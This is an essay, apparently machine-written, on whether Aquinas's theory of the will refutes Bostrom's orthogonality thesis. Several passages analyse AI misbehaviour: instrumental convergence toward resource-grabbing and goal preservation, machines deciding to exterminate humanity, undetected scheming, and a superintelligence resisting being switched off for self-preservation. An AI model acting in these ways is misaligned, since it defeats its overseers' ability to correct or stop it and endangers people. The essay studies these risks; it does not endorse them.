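# Thomist intellectualism about the will and the orthogonality thesis

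## Intellectualism about the will and the orthogonality thesis

Thomist intellectualism about the will derives from the Dominican friar Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274). Its central claim is that a person wills something because their intellect presents it as good. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012, is a claim about artificial minds. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent wants for its own sake.

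Some Thomists think that Aquinas's theory, if true, refutes Bostrom's thesis. They argue that a superintelligence, a mind far abler than any human's, would understand the good better than people do and, if wanting follows understanding, would want it. The full argument has six premises, the last being that what is truly good for such a being excludes destroying or wronging human beings. How far it succeeds depends largely on what each side means by "good" and "intelligence".

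### Intellect, will and the good in Aquinas

For Aquinas, the intellect is the power by which a person grasps what things are in general terms and judges what is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Aquinas* (2022), he counts imagination and memory among the senses, so a person sees, remembers or imagines a particular cat through the senses but needs the intellect to form the concept of a cat. People also use the intellect to join concepts into judgements and to reason from one judgement to another. Aquinas thought that animals have real cognitive skills without an intellect, because an "estimative power" seated in the brain lets them recognise that wolves are dangerous or that straw is useful for a nest.

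Aquinas calls the will rational appetite. He uses "appetite" for any inclination of a thing towards something. A heavy body tends downwards without any awareness. A lion that sees a deer desires what its senses present to it. Human beings have sensory desires too, but they can also want things because they understand them to be good, and the will is the power to want in this way. The two kinds of desire can conflict. Hoffmann and Michon (2017), in *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism*, give the example of a person with gluten intolerance who craves beer but has a rational desire to avoid it.

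In *The Objects of the Will*, a question in his *Summa theologiae*, Aquinas argues that the will can want only the good. He reasons that nothing has an inclination except towards what is like it and suits it, and that whatever exists is good to the extent that it exists, so every inclination is towards some good. A natural inclination, such as a stone's, tends towards a good that exists in reality, whereas the will tends towards a good as the person apprehends it. Since people can apprehend wrongly, what they want need only appear good to them. Hoffmann and Michon's alcoholic, who considers abstinence bad and overdrinking good, is still pursuing something as good. The will avoids what a person sees as bad.

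Aquinas uses "good" broadly in *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947), where to be good is to be in some way desirable. Things are desirable so far as they are perfect, since everything desires its own perfection, and they are perfect so far as they are actual, that is, so far as they have the being that belongs to them. Liking a thing therefore does not make it good. An eye is bad when it lacks sharpness of sight, and a man is bad when he lacks some virtue. Aquinas also counts pleasant and useful things as goods, alongside noble ones, so his claim that people will only the good is compatible with their willing many things that are morally wrong.

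People want most things for the sake of something else, and Aquinas argues in *Man's Ultimate End* that such chains must stop at an ultimate end. Without one, nobody would desire anything, because each thing in the chain is desired for what it leads to. He then argues that a person can have only one ultimate end at a time. An ultimate end is what someone wills as a perfect and complete good, and it would not be complete if it left anything else to desire. A person need not keep this end in mind, just as a traveller takes each step because of the destination without thinking about it every time.

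This last end is happiness, in the old sense of a complete life that lacks nothing it needs. Aquinas distinguishes the idea of happiness from the thing in which a person looks for it. Everyone wants complete fulfilment, but some seek it in riches and others in pleasure. Those who sin still seek it, but in the wrong place. He compares this to taste. Everyone enjoys sweetness, and some prefer wine while others prefer honey, but the sweetest thing, absolutely speaking, is the one that pleases the person with the best taste. He thinks human beings find complete fulfilment in the vision of God, which they can have fully only in the life to come.

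In *The Will*, Aquinas holds that the will adheres to happiness by natural necessity, much as the intellect adheres to first principles it cannot doubt. But he denies that people will everything by necessity, because a person can be happy without many particular goods, and these do not compel the will. Happiness really lies in God, but even he does not compel the will until a person sees him and is certain of that connection.

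Later scholastics summed up the will's dependence on knowledge in the adage *nihil volitum nisi praecognitum*, nothing is willed unless first known. Aquinas gives his own version in the same question, in reply to a puzzle about regress. If a person must understand something before willing it, and must will to think before understanding it, neither act could ever begin. Aquinas answers that the sequence starts with the intellect, because every movement of the will requires a prior apprehension, while some apprehensions occur without any prior movement of the will.

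### The voluntarist alternative

Other medieval thinkers accepted the adage but concluded much less from it. Historians call a theory of agency intellectualist if it gives primary importance to the intellect, and voluntarist if it gives primary importance to the will. According to *Intellectualism and voluntarism* (2011), the labels properly apply only from the later Middle Ages, when philosophers had come to think of the will as a power in its own right. The divide becomes clear in the early 1270s. *Intellectualism and voluntarism* describes intellectualists as stressing the causal role of the object that a person apprehends as good, and voluntarists as stressing the will's determination of itself.

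*Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy* (2020) reads the theologian Henry of Ghent as holding that a person can choose against the intellect's own judgement of what is best. On this reading, the desirable object, as the intellect presents it, is only a *causa sine qua non*, meaning that there would be no act of will without it, but it does not bring the act about. Henry could still say that nothing is willed unless first known, and De Wulf, in *History of Medieval Philosophy*, reports that this dictum had the same force for both parties to the dispute. The dictum implies only that a superintelligence would have to know of something in order to want it. To conclude that it would want what it knows to be best, a Thomist also needs the intellectualist account of the will.

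Scholars have long disagreed about whether Aquinas belongs wholly on that side. His early critics accused him of making choice a mere effect of judgement, and some modern scholars read him similarly without meaning it as an accusation. Hoffmann and Michon argue that he rejected any such determinism. Here "intellectualism" means the looser view that what a person wills is explained mainly by what their intellect judges to be good, and most readers would agree that Aquinas held it.

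### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012) begins *The Superintelligent Will* by warning against imagining artificial minds as human-like. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but they are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. An artificial mind could lie far outside the human cluster and need not care about food, reputation, offspring or fairness. Bostrom thinks we can easily conceive of an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate decimals of pi for ever, or maximize the number of paperclips. The last of these, known as the paperclip maximizer, has become the standard example.

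He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes", meaning that possible agents can differ in one without differing in the other. In principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, though Bostrom qualifies both halves of this claim with the words "more or less". On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, every point, with some exceptions, stands for a logically possible agent.

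The case for the orthogonality thesis depends on how intelligence is defined. Bostrom means something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". On that definition the thesis is appealing, since a search for the best plan can serve any goal. A planner that can work out how to supply a continent with vaccine can use the same abilities to supply it with paperclips.

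Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it than he means by "intelligence". He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be superb at predicting events and arranging his affairs, which would make him highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

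Bostrom lists three kinds of exception to the orthogonality thesis. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motives, because these take up memory. For an agent to have a motive, the motive may need to be integrated with the way the agent makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. Finally, some combinations of intelligence and motives may not last in minds that can alter themselves. For example, an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

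Bostrom called these constraints "weak" in 2012 but dropped the adjective in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares the two texts and argues that the exceptions, taken strictly, defeat the thesis, since huge numbers of goals are beyond the grasp of a given mind and huge numbers undermine themselves. That seems right about the graph as a whole, but it does little to rule out the paperclip maximizer, whose goal is simple enough for a modest mind to hold and easier to achieve with more intelligence. The limits that come from memory and processing power also loosen as intelligence rises, so they are tightest for the least intelligent minds, which nobody is worried about.

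The example is alarming because of a companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. Staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, growing more capable and acquiring resources are useful for almost any purpose. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Human beings might threaten such an agent's plans, and Bostrom notes that they "certainly constitute physical resources".

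### Possible, buildable, likely

People who argue about orthogonality often have different claims in mind. One is that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible, in that nothing in the nature of intelligence rules it out. Another is that engineers could build one. A third is that the superintelligences people do build are likely to have goals of this kind, or at least goals unrelated to their intelligence.

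Bostrom states his thesis as a claim about possibility. He notes that it does not imply that someone who knew how to build a superintelligence could easily, in practice, give it an arbitrary goal or one that respects human beings. He also says that a machine that values only the decimals of pi is probably technically easier to build than one that values human welfare, but he bases this on the simplicity of the first goal, not on orthogonality.

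The claim about likelihood needs a different kind of evidence. The orthogonality thesis includes no claim about correlation, although the word "orthogonal" can suggest that intelligence and final goals are uncorrelated. If nearly all developers wanted their systems to be benevolent, and benevolence were no harder to instil than any other goal, almost every superintelligence might be benevolent, but a paperclip maximizer would still be just as possible.

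To refute the thesis as Bostrom states it, an opponent must therefore show that high intelligence makes a broad class of goals impossible. Ruling out one or two combinations would not be enough, because the thesis is qualified by "more or less". Success would also settle the other questions, since nobody can build what is impossible. The Thomist argument is the right kind of argument for this because it starts from what an intellect and a will are, so its conclusion, if it follows, applies to every being that has them.

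A Thomist argument could bear on AI safety without refuting Bostrom's thesis. A paperclip maximizer that is logically possible but could never be built would harm nobody. Showing only that greater understanding tends to improve what a mind wants would not refute the thesis, but it would still give some reason to expect less harm from AI.

### Where the two claims collide

Suppose someone builds the paperclip maximizer and it has an intellect in Aquinas's sense. At first, his theory seems to allow for such an agent. He knew that some people make riches their whole aim, and the maximizer seems similar, except that it pursues paperclips. Paperclips even count as good in a thin sense, since Aquinas thinks that whatever exists is good insofar as it exists.

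The trouble lies in Aquinas's diagnosis of the miser. Aquinas thinks the miser wants complete fulfilment, as everyone does, but looks for it in money, which can't provide it. The miser's ruling aim therefore rests on a mistake that better understanding can in principle correct. Bostrom's maximizer has made no mistake, because it wants paperclips for their own sake and not as a way to a complete good. Whatever it learns makes it better at producing them. It would even have an instrumental reason to protect the goal from change, since an agent that stops valuing paperclips will probably make fewer. Both thinkers describe agents whose aims derive from something wanted for its own sake. For Aquinas, nature fixes that final end under a general description that is the same for everyone, while for Bostrom it can be almost anything.

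Aquinas and Bostrom contradict each other only if they are talking about the same beings, and they may not be. By Bostrom's definition, a machine is more intelligent than people if it predicts and plans better. Aquinas held that things without reason cannot have a will, because they cannot apprehend anything universal, but he thought that animals, which lack reason, have a good deal of practical skill. If the maximizer is like these animals but far more skilled, his theory gives no reason to expect it to want what is truly good. The word "intelligence" makes this possibility easy to miss, because in ordinary speech a more intelligent machine has a greater intellect, and Aquinas's account of the will then seems to apply to it.

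A planning system could serve any goal, but it does not follow that a being which understood what things are, and what is good about them, could have any goal. Bostrom does not claim that it follows. He allows that a fully rational agent might find moral facts motivating, and holds only that a system could plan superbly without being fully rational in that sense. He prefers the thinner definition of intelligence because he is interested in what powerful systems will do, and a system can be very powerful without meeting a richer standard of reason.

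So the Thomist has to show that skill on the scale Bostrom imagines requires an intellect. The Thomist has some grounds for this, since a machine that turned a planet's industry over to paperclips would have to deal with metals, laws and human beings under general descriptions, and keep track of what is true of them. Bostrom's side can reply that a machine could use general descriptions well enough to plan with them without grasping what a human being is, and that making paperclips does not require such a grasp.

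## The argument that a true intellect would want the good

Suppose the Thomist wins the point about intellect, so that no machine could reach the level Bostrom imagines without grasping what things are. That alone would not make the machine safe. The Thomist needs five further premises, and together they make up the convergence argument, on which a mind that understands enough will want the good:

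1. A superintelligence would have an intellect in Aquinas's sense.
2. Whatever has an intellect has a will.
3. Whatever the will wants, it wants as something good.
4. A greater intellect knows better what is truly good.
5. The will follows what the intellect judges to be best.
6. What is truly good for such a being to will excludes destroying or wronging human beings.

Therefore, a superintelligence would want the good, and so would not want to destroy or wrong human beings.

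Premises 1 and 2 imply that the machine has a will. By premise 3, its aims depend on its view of what is good, which can be true or false. By premise 4, the machine is more likely than we are to hold the true view. By premise 5, it wants what is good according to that view, and by premise 6, what it wants leaves human beings unharmed.

### Why it takes all six

Without premise 1, the other five premises could be true of human beings and angels and still not apply to a machine that only predicts and plans.

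Without premise 2, a machine might understand the good completely and want nothing. Such a machine could still be dangerous if engineers connected it to a planner that maximizes paperclips. The combined system could use its knowledge of what people value to predict and outmanoeuvre them.

The argument needs premise 3 if premise 5 covers only judgements about means. Premise 5 ties the will to the intellect's judgement of what is best, but "best" can mean best for some purpose. A mind that wanted paperclips without seeing anything good in them could still judge which factory design was best and build that one. Its will would follow its judgement about means, but its final goal would not rest on any judgement. If a mind wants even its final goal as something good, the goal involves a belief that better understanding could correct. If premise 5 covers final goals as well as means, it already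 contains most of premise 3.

Without premise 4, a superintelligence could be like a very able miser, efficiently pursuing something it wrongly believes is good. The premise says only that a superintelligence would know the good better than people do, which does not guarantee that it would know enough. But the argument requires little moral knowledge. Most people already know that exterminating humanity would be wrong, so a machine with an ordinary adult's moral knowledge would know it too. The danger is a machine that surpasses people in every other kind of knowledge but never acquires moral knowledge.

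Leonard Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024) shows how much depends on premise 5. Dung allows that a superintelligence might know which goals are morally right and be able to reconsider its own. But in most situations it would have no more instrumental reason to change them than the paperclip maximizer does. Someone who wants their football team to win has a reason to keep that goal, since with a different one they might play for the other side. The mind Dung describes revises its goals only when doing so serves the goals it already has. A Thomist will reply that nothing with a will is like that, but this reply restates premise 5, which needs its own defence.

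Premise 6 is needed to infer that a good machine would also be safe for us. A machine could satisfy the first five premises and conclude that the best use of the earth's resources was to support beings much happier than we are. If that were true, the machine's goodness would not protect us.

### Costa's Thomist version

Gonçalo Costa gives a Thomist version of the argument in *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind* (2026), an essay written as a digression from his online course on Thomist philosophy. He begins with films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, in which a machine typically becomes self-aware, calculates that humanity is a threat or a nuisance, and decides to exterminate it. Costa asks where that decision comes from, since deciding to exterminate humanity involves wanting something, and he does not see why intelligence alone should give a machine wants.

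Bostrom could agree with that much, since for him final goals come from somewhere other than intelligence. Costa objects to this whole picture of the mind. He thinks screenwriters have taken it from voluntarism, which he traces from the decline of scholasticism through Descartes and Hobbes to Nietzsche. On this picture, people simply desire what they desire, and the intellect calculates how to get it. In Thomism, the will instead follows the intellect's judgement, provided that passion does not dominate us.

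Costa's "voluntarism" is wider than the medieval kind. Henry of Ghent thought the will could choose against the intellect's judgement, but he did not reduce the intellect to a means of calculation. The view Costa attacks is closer to the one philosophers associate with David Hume, on which reason serves desires it did not produce. The difference matters because someone could reject the Humean view, agree that a superintelligence would understand the moral law, and still hold, with Henry, that it might choose to break it.

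Costa then supposes, for the sake of argument, that a machine had a true intellect superior to ours. Such an intellect would grasp the essences of things and the order of reality, including objective moral truths. He regards exterminating the human race as intrinsically evil, and thinks that a healthy human being can see this without an argument and that a greater intellect would see it much more clearly. This easy case supports premise 4 and the part of premise 6 that concerns extermination. It gives less support to the rest of premise 6, which also rules out wronging people. A machine could take over human affairs for our own good without exterminating anyone, and whether it wronged us would not be obvious to everyone.

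He adds that denying his conclusion seems to imply that Hitler's conclusions were rational, even if his premises were false. That objection does not apply to Bostrom, who leaves open whether a brilliant planner's aims are rational.

Costa also thinks that no machine can have an intellect, because inert matter cannot acquire an intellectual soul. He suggests "Artificial Stupidity" as a better name for today's language models. So he argues both that a machine with a true intellect is impossible and that, if one existed, it would spare us.

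The two parts are consistent, but together they offer little comfort. If no machine can have an intellect, the second part applies to nothing that anyone will build. The machines people build will lack the knowledge of good that was supposed to make a superior mind safe, and Costa himself writes of the "sociopathic blindness" of silicon. His position would be reassuring only if a machine without an intellect could not be dangerous, and he does not argue for that. Aquinas gives no reason to think such a machine would be harmless, since a wolf has no intellect and no will in his sense but is still dangerous to sheep.

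Costa also says that AI cannot discern mathematical laws. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, so he must mean more by "discern" than finding a law and proving it. But the more discernment requires, the more a machine can do without an intellect, and the less his conditional applies to the machines that worry Bostrom.

### Few Thomists argue this way

Few others argue as Costa does. Thomists who write about AI tend to reject premise 1 and go no further. Edward Feser (2014), a Thomist philosopher, holds that whatever has an intellect has a will and that the will follows the intellect. But Feser (2026) denies that AI has human-level intelligence, so on his view those principles do not apply to any machine. In *Virtuous AI?*, Mariusz Tabaczek allows that one could argue AI can develop virtue on a thin definition, which requires only a stable and reliable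 disposition that improves its possessor, but he finds it highly unlikely on Aquinas's own account.

Other Catholic writers take the danger more seriously and do not rely on the machine's own goodness to prevent it. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, argues in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that people have a moral duty to ensure that AI never becomes humanity's master. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Stefan Riedener asks whether humanity should do anything to reduce the risk of its own extinction, but leaves aside the case where another form of intelligence replaces us.

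The nearest parallel to Costa's argument comes from outside Thomism. Micah Redding, director of the Christian Transhumanist Association, maintains in his talk *Playing God* (2024) that the Catholic and Orthodox traditions reject the orthogonality thesis. He quotes the theologian David Bentley Hart, who holds that the better a rational will knows the good, the more it longs for it, once it is free of the forces that distort reason. Redding summarizes this view as "intelligence itself is alignment". His practical advice is more cautious. He expects any drives that engineers hard-code to mutate away within a few generations, and recommends drawing AI systems into relationships of reason, communication and trust.

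Redding sees that Satan is a problem for this view, since Satan is supposed to be a mind second only to God, and he turned against God. Redding replies that Satan is not a superintelligence but something more like a beast or a parasite, citing Dante's picture of a monster trapped in ice. A Thomist can't easily give this reply, because Aquinas thinks the first angel to sin was probably the highest of all. He argues for this in *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra gentiles*, where he also argues that any voluntary agent short of God can sin if left to its own nature. In a passage quoted in Church Life Journal's *Surnaturel*, he explains that passion cannot cloud an angel's choice as it can ours, but an angel does not know everything at once and may judge wrongly by failing to consider something it should have.

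So Aquinas believed that at least one being with a will, no passions and an intellect far above ours chose evil. He could not have accepted both premises 4 and 5 as exceptionless laws. If they describe only what usually happens, they support only the conclusion that a superintelligence would probably want the good. In *demonic possession and artificial intelligence* (2025), Dhananjay Jagannathan describes Aquinas's demons as hostile intelligences. He uses Aquinas's account of them to explain how technology can manipulate people through their imagination, and does not find it reassuring about AI. He treats the superintelligence that turns on its makers mainly as science fiction.

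### A secular version

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without Aquinas in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. The argument starts from Parfit's example of a man who does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The blogger thinks that a fully rational version of this man would recognise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would start to care. Likewise, the blogger argues, a mind far more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would recognise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its aims.

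Bostrom's side can reply that the machine might gain only instrumental intelligence. Bentham's Bulldog answers that instrumental reasoning is one part of a general ability to reason, and that the machines people fear most have this general ability. The blogger compares them to human beings, whom evolution shaped to reproduce but whose reasoning ability also let them do moral philosophy. The blogger adds that a machine that took over the earth would surely know calculus and modal truths (truths about what is possible or necessary), such as that there cannot be a married bachelor. If a machine can find such non-physical truths, the blogger expects it to find moral truths too.

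The comparison with calculus is weaker than it looks. A paperclip maximizer needs calculus to design its factories, and it would make fewer paperclips if it got the calculus wrong. Being wrong about morality would not reduce its output. It would need to know what people believe is right in order to predict them, but that is knowledge about people rather than about morality.

A commenter on the essay also gave a reason to doubt the comparison with modal truths. He pictured all possible beliefs as a spider's web with many centres, each a fully coherent set. Reasoning makes a mind more coherent and so moves it towards some centre, but nothing marks out the true one, and a mind that starts in the wrong place may never reach it. False beliefs about what is possible may turn out to contradict themselves, but false moral beliefs do not seem to. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning can do more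 than make existing beliefs coherent, because it can also lead a mind to grasp truths that were not among them. Premise 4 depends on which of them is right.

Bentham's Bulldog presented the argument as a reason to doubt the orthogonality thesis, and put the thesis's probability near 50 per cent. The argument depends on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. The blogger put the probability of realism at about 85 per cent, then raised it to 92.5 per cent on the grounds that if realism is false then nothing matters, so there is perhaps nothing to lose by assuming it is true. But this is a wager, which can bear only on what people should do. It cannot make it more likely that there are moral facts for a machine to discover.

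Bentham's Bulldog has since become more cautious about premise 4. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger says it is "not obvious" whether general superintelligence would bring exceptional ability in philosophy, and gives odds of perhaps 60 per cent that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger wants AIs eventually to make most high-stakes decisions, but only after they meet several conditions, including intelligence and strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming. Someone sure that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good would not need that evidence.

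### Where Costa claims more

Both versions need premises 4 and 5, since in both a more able mind discovers what is good and acts on it. The secular version also needs a counterpart to premise 1, that a superintelligence would reason well in general, but this premise does not involve essences or souls. Bentham's Bulldog thinks machines could reason well in general, whereas Costa thinks they can never meet the standard in premise 1.

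Bentham's Bulldog does not use premises 2 and 3. The essay starts with an agent that already has goals and holds that reason can revise them. This leaves premise 5 open to objection, because Parfit's example shows at most that it is irrational to ignore future Tuesdays, and a highly intelligent mind might be irrational in just that way. Denying that possibility comes close to assuming the conclusion. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, considers another argument, which combines moral realism with moral internalism, the view that judging an act to be required brings some motivation to do it. Costa offers a deeper explanation, which is that a will wants the good by its nature, so a mind that learns what is truly good is learning about something it already wanted.

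The versions differ most over premise 6. Costa holds that a superior intellect would never exterminate humanity, because extermination is intrinsically evil. Bentham's Bulldog expects a machine that knew the moral truth to kill us only if that were objectively good, and accepts that in that case we ought to die. The secular argument therefore doesn't show that humanity would survive. Showing that requires Costa's stronger claim, which rests on a particular moral theory as well as on a theory of the will.

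### Which concepts bear on which premises

| Concept | Premise | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence: skill at finding means to any end | 1 | Whether great power requires an intellect |
| Artifact: a made thing whose purpose comes from its maker or user | 1, 2 | Whether a machine could have an intellect, or ends of its own |
| Guise of the good: the thesis that people desire things, and act on purpose, only for the sake of some apparent good | 3 | Whether a mind could want something without seeing any good in it |
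| Last end | 3, 6 | Whether all wills share one ultimate aim, and whether it protects others |
| Synderesis: the inborn habit by which the intellect holds the first principles of action | 4 | Whether every intellect starts with some moral knowledge |
| Natural law: the principles of right action that reason can know from the ends proper to human nature | 4, 6 | Whether a non-human mind would know them, and whether they would bind it |
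| Prudence: right judgement about the particular case, which for Aquinas requires rightly ordered desires | 4 | Whether intellect alone is enough for knowing what to do |
| Non-consideration: failing to attend, at the moment of choice, to a rule one knows | 4, 5 | How a mind that knows better can still choose badly |
| Specification and exercise: what an act of will is directed to, and whether the will acts at all | 5 | How much of willing the intellect explains |
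| Voluntarism | 5 | Whether knowing the best settles what a mind wants |
| Affections for advantage and for justice: in the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus, the will's inclinations to its own perfection and to what is good in its own right | 5 | Whether a will might pursue its own good over what is just |
| Moral internalism | 5 | Whether moral judgement motivates by itself |

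## Specification and exercise in Aquinas's account of the will

Aquinas explicitly supports premise 2. In *Whether there is will in God*, an article early in the *Summa theologiae*, he writes that "in every intellectual being there is will". Whether he supports premise 5 depends on how strongly one reads the premise. On a strong reading, a being necessarily wills whatever it judges best. On a weaker reading, its judgement explains what it wills but does not make that willing inevitable. The convergence argument needs the strong reading to guarantee that a superintelligence would want the good, but around 1270 Aquinas took care to deny that people choose by necessity.

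### Why an intellect comes with a will

Aquinas's argument for premise 2 starts from things that have no mind. Everything has a form, which makes it the kind of thing it is. He thinks each thing tends towards the perfection that belongs to its form, and rests in that perfection once it has it. A being with an intellect also takes on the forms of other things by understanding them, so it tends towards the good as it understands it. Aquinas counts both seeking a good and resting in it as acts of will, so he can say that God has a will although God lacks nothing.

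In *The will of the angels* he reaches the same result by ranking appetites, from those of stones through those of animals to those of beings with an intellect. An animal inclines towards particular things, such as something sweet, without knowing what goodness is. A being with an intellect grasps goodness in general, so it can incline towards anything it sees as good. Since angels have intellects, they must have wills.

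The argument depends on the claim that everything inclines towards its own good, which Aquinas supports by saying that all things flow from God's will. Someone who thinks that a falling stone isn't inclined towards anything has little reason to accept the rest of the scale. On that person's view, a system might sort things into good and bad, even correctly, without caring about any of them. The fact that people who understand a good usually want it doesn't settle the matter, because people have desires long before they understand much, and those desires might explain the wanting.

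Even if one accepts the argument, its conclusion is modest. According to *Of God and His Creatures*, every being by nature seeks its own perfection and preservation, and intelligent beings seek these by their wills. Premise 2 would therefore give a superintelligence a will directed first at its own good. Premise 6 concerns whether that good includes ours.

The argument is also awkward for premise 5, because Aquinas denies that the will is tied to any one particular good for the same reason that he holds every intellect has a will. An arrow goes where the archer sends it, and a sheep runs from a wolf because nature has implanted that judgement in it. But a being that grasps goodness in general can judge one thing or another to be good, and Aquinas concludes that "wherever there is intellect, there is free-will".

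### Two ways of moving the will

In the sixth of his disputed questions *On Evil* (*De malo*; English edition 2003), Aquinas asks whether people choose freely or by necessity. He calls the view that they choose by necessity heretical. He also counts it among the oddest opinions in philosophy, because it would make deliberation, advice, punishment and praise senseless. He compares a person choosing to an architect who has conceived of a house only in general, and so may build a square one or a round one. People also understand goods in general terms, so their understanding leaves open which particular thing they will pursue.

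Aquinas distinguishes two ways a power can change. Exercise concerns whether the power acts, and specification concerns which act it performs. Sight, for example, is sometimes at work and sometimes not, and when it is at work it may see white or black. For the will, exercise is willing or not willing, and specification is willing this or that.

The intellect specifies what a person wills by presenting an object as good. Aquinas calls this formal causation, because the object makes the act the kind of act it is, just as heat makes an action a case of heating. The will is responsible for exercise, meaning that it moves itself and the person's other powers to act. Its object is the good in general, and Aquinas thinks that whoever is in charge of a whole end directs those in charge of its parts. In *Of That Which Moves The Will* he compares the will to a commander who is responsible for the order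 of the whole army and so gives orders to the captain of a single company. Truth is the good of the intellect and so part of the good in general, which is why a person can start to think about something because they want to know the answer.

Intellect and will therefore move each other, but in different respects, and Aquinas does not consider this circular. As Hoffmann and Michon put it, the person is the source of her acts, by means of her will. Her intellect and will are not separate agents within her.

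### A patient decides on a medicine

Aquinas gives the example of a sick person who wants to be healthy and thinks about how to recover. She works out that a physician could heal her and that a certain medicine would help, and she wills to take it. Her intellect specified each act of will by presenting first health and then the medicine as good. But she began to deliberate because she already wanted health. When Aquinas says that the will moves itself, he means that by willing an end, a person brings herself to will the means.

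Her choice is not inevitable. Aquinas says deliberation can lead to contrary conclusions, and what is good for health may not be good for enjoyment. If she dwells on the medicine's bitter taste, she may leave it on the table.

Aquinas gives three explanations of why one consideration wins when a person chooses. She may weigh health against pleasure and find that health matters more, in which case reason moves her will. She may think of one circumstance and overlook another, perhaps because something has just reminded her of the first. Or her state may explain it, since an angry person finds different things fitting from a calm one, and a sick person regards food differently from a healthy one. She can change some of these states, for example by calming down, though habits are harder to change than emotions. A superintelligence might be much better than we are at weighing considerations, but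 the strong reading of premise 5 also requires that its choices never be settled by what it happens to notice or by the state it is in.

Aquinas still has to explain how she first came to want health. She had not always been actively willing it, so at some point she began. If she brought herself to will it by deliberating, she must already have willed to deliberate, and that act of will would need an earlier deliberation, and so on without end. Aquinas concludes that something outside her first moved her will. He rejects the stars as the cause, because the will belongs to reason and no physical body can act directly on it.

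The outside mover is God. Aquinas argues that only the cause of a thing's nature can give it a natural movement. Someone can throw a stone upwards, for example, but that movement isn't natural to the stone. He thinks that only God causes the will, so only God can move it naturally from outside. He also argues that only God, as the universal good, could give anything an inclination to good in general. God moves each thing in the way that suits its nature, so he moves the will without fixing what it chooses. Within that general inclination a person "determines himself by his reason to will this or that". Through grace, however, God sometimes moves people to will some definite good.

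Applications of Thomism to machines rarely mention this part of the theory, which limits what engineers could do. On Aquinas's account only God can cause a will, so engineers could not give a machine one. If God gave a machine a will, its engineers would be in much the same position as an angel dealing with a human being. An angel can influence a person's will by putting things before the person's intellect, but can't move the will from within. The engineers therefore could not install a final goal, as Bostrom imagines designers doing. They could at most change how things looked to the machine, by persuading it or, if it had anything like emotions, by working on those.

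### Why only a perfect good compels

Aquinas explains what compels the will by comparing it with sight. In *The manner in which the will is moved*, a neighbouring question of the *Summa*, he says that a person shown something coloured all over can't help seeing it unless they look away. If only part of it is coloured, they can avoid seeing it by looking at the rest.

Good is the object of the will, as colour is the object of sight. A person who thinks about something that is good from every point of view can find no reason against it and cannot will its opposite. Any lesser good lacks something, and a person can reject it by attending to what it lacks. Aquinas thinks that only happiness, the complete good, is good from every point of view. The patient can refuse the medicine and even risk her health for something else, but she can't will to be unhappy.

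On this account, a person can decline even a very great good if it has a small drawback. Aquinas also requires that the person see the good as suitable in the particular case, because choices are about particular things. Someone may agree that medicine is good for the sick but not be moved at all by the bottle in front of them.

The will's necessary desire for happiness concerns specification. As to exercise, nothing in this life compels the will, not even happiness, because a person can always avoid thinking about it. In *On Evil*, Aquinas compares this to heat, which would not necessarily make people warm if they could repel it at will. He holds that the blessed in heaven, by contrast, who see God, cannot help loving him.

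*On Evil* also lists existing, living and understanding among the things that everyone wants by nature, and says that the will chooses such things by natural necessity. In the *Summa* Aquinas explains that this is true of existing and living because nobody can reach happiness without them. Yet he also holds that particular goods do not compel the will. John Bowlin, in *Psychology and Theodicy in Aquinas* (1998), resolves the difficulty by distinguishing wishing from intending. Everyone necessarily wishes for health, but a person may at any given moment intend something incompatible with it.

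If that is right, a superintelligence with a will of this kind would by nature want to keep existing. This would give it a more basic reason to protect itself than the instrumental one Bostrom gives, and could lead it to oppose anyone who tried to switch it off.

### Did Aquinas become a voluntarist?

In the first part of the *Summa*, which he wrote a few years earlier, Aquinas stopped the regress at the intellect rather than at God's movement of the will. From the 1920s onwards, the historian Odon Lottin argued that the later texts mark a real development. According to Lonergan's *St. Thomas on Gratia Operans* (1942), Lottin thought that Aquinas was responding to the determinism of the Parisian Averroists, named after the Arabic philosopher Averroes.

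Michał Paluch's *Is Aquinas a Voluntarist* (2016) divides the alleged development into three changes. In the first, Aquinas goes from explaining the intellect's influence on choice by final causality, the way a goal moves someone, to explaining it by formal causality. In the second, he comes to describe the will as able to start a movement of its own, and not only to respond to the intellect. In the third, he comes to describe God as setting the will in motion instead of the intellect.

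Bowlin reports that for much of the twentieth century the leading interpreters, Lottin and Lonergan among them, took Aquinas's mature view to be fundamentally voluntarist. Later, J. B. Korolec and Alan Donagan defended the opposite reading, that the will is a passive power under the intellect's control. Daniel Westberg tried to move beyond the dispute by arguing that, for Aquinas, reason and will combine in a single act of choice. On this reading, reason supplies the act's form and will its matter, so neither has priority.

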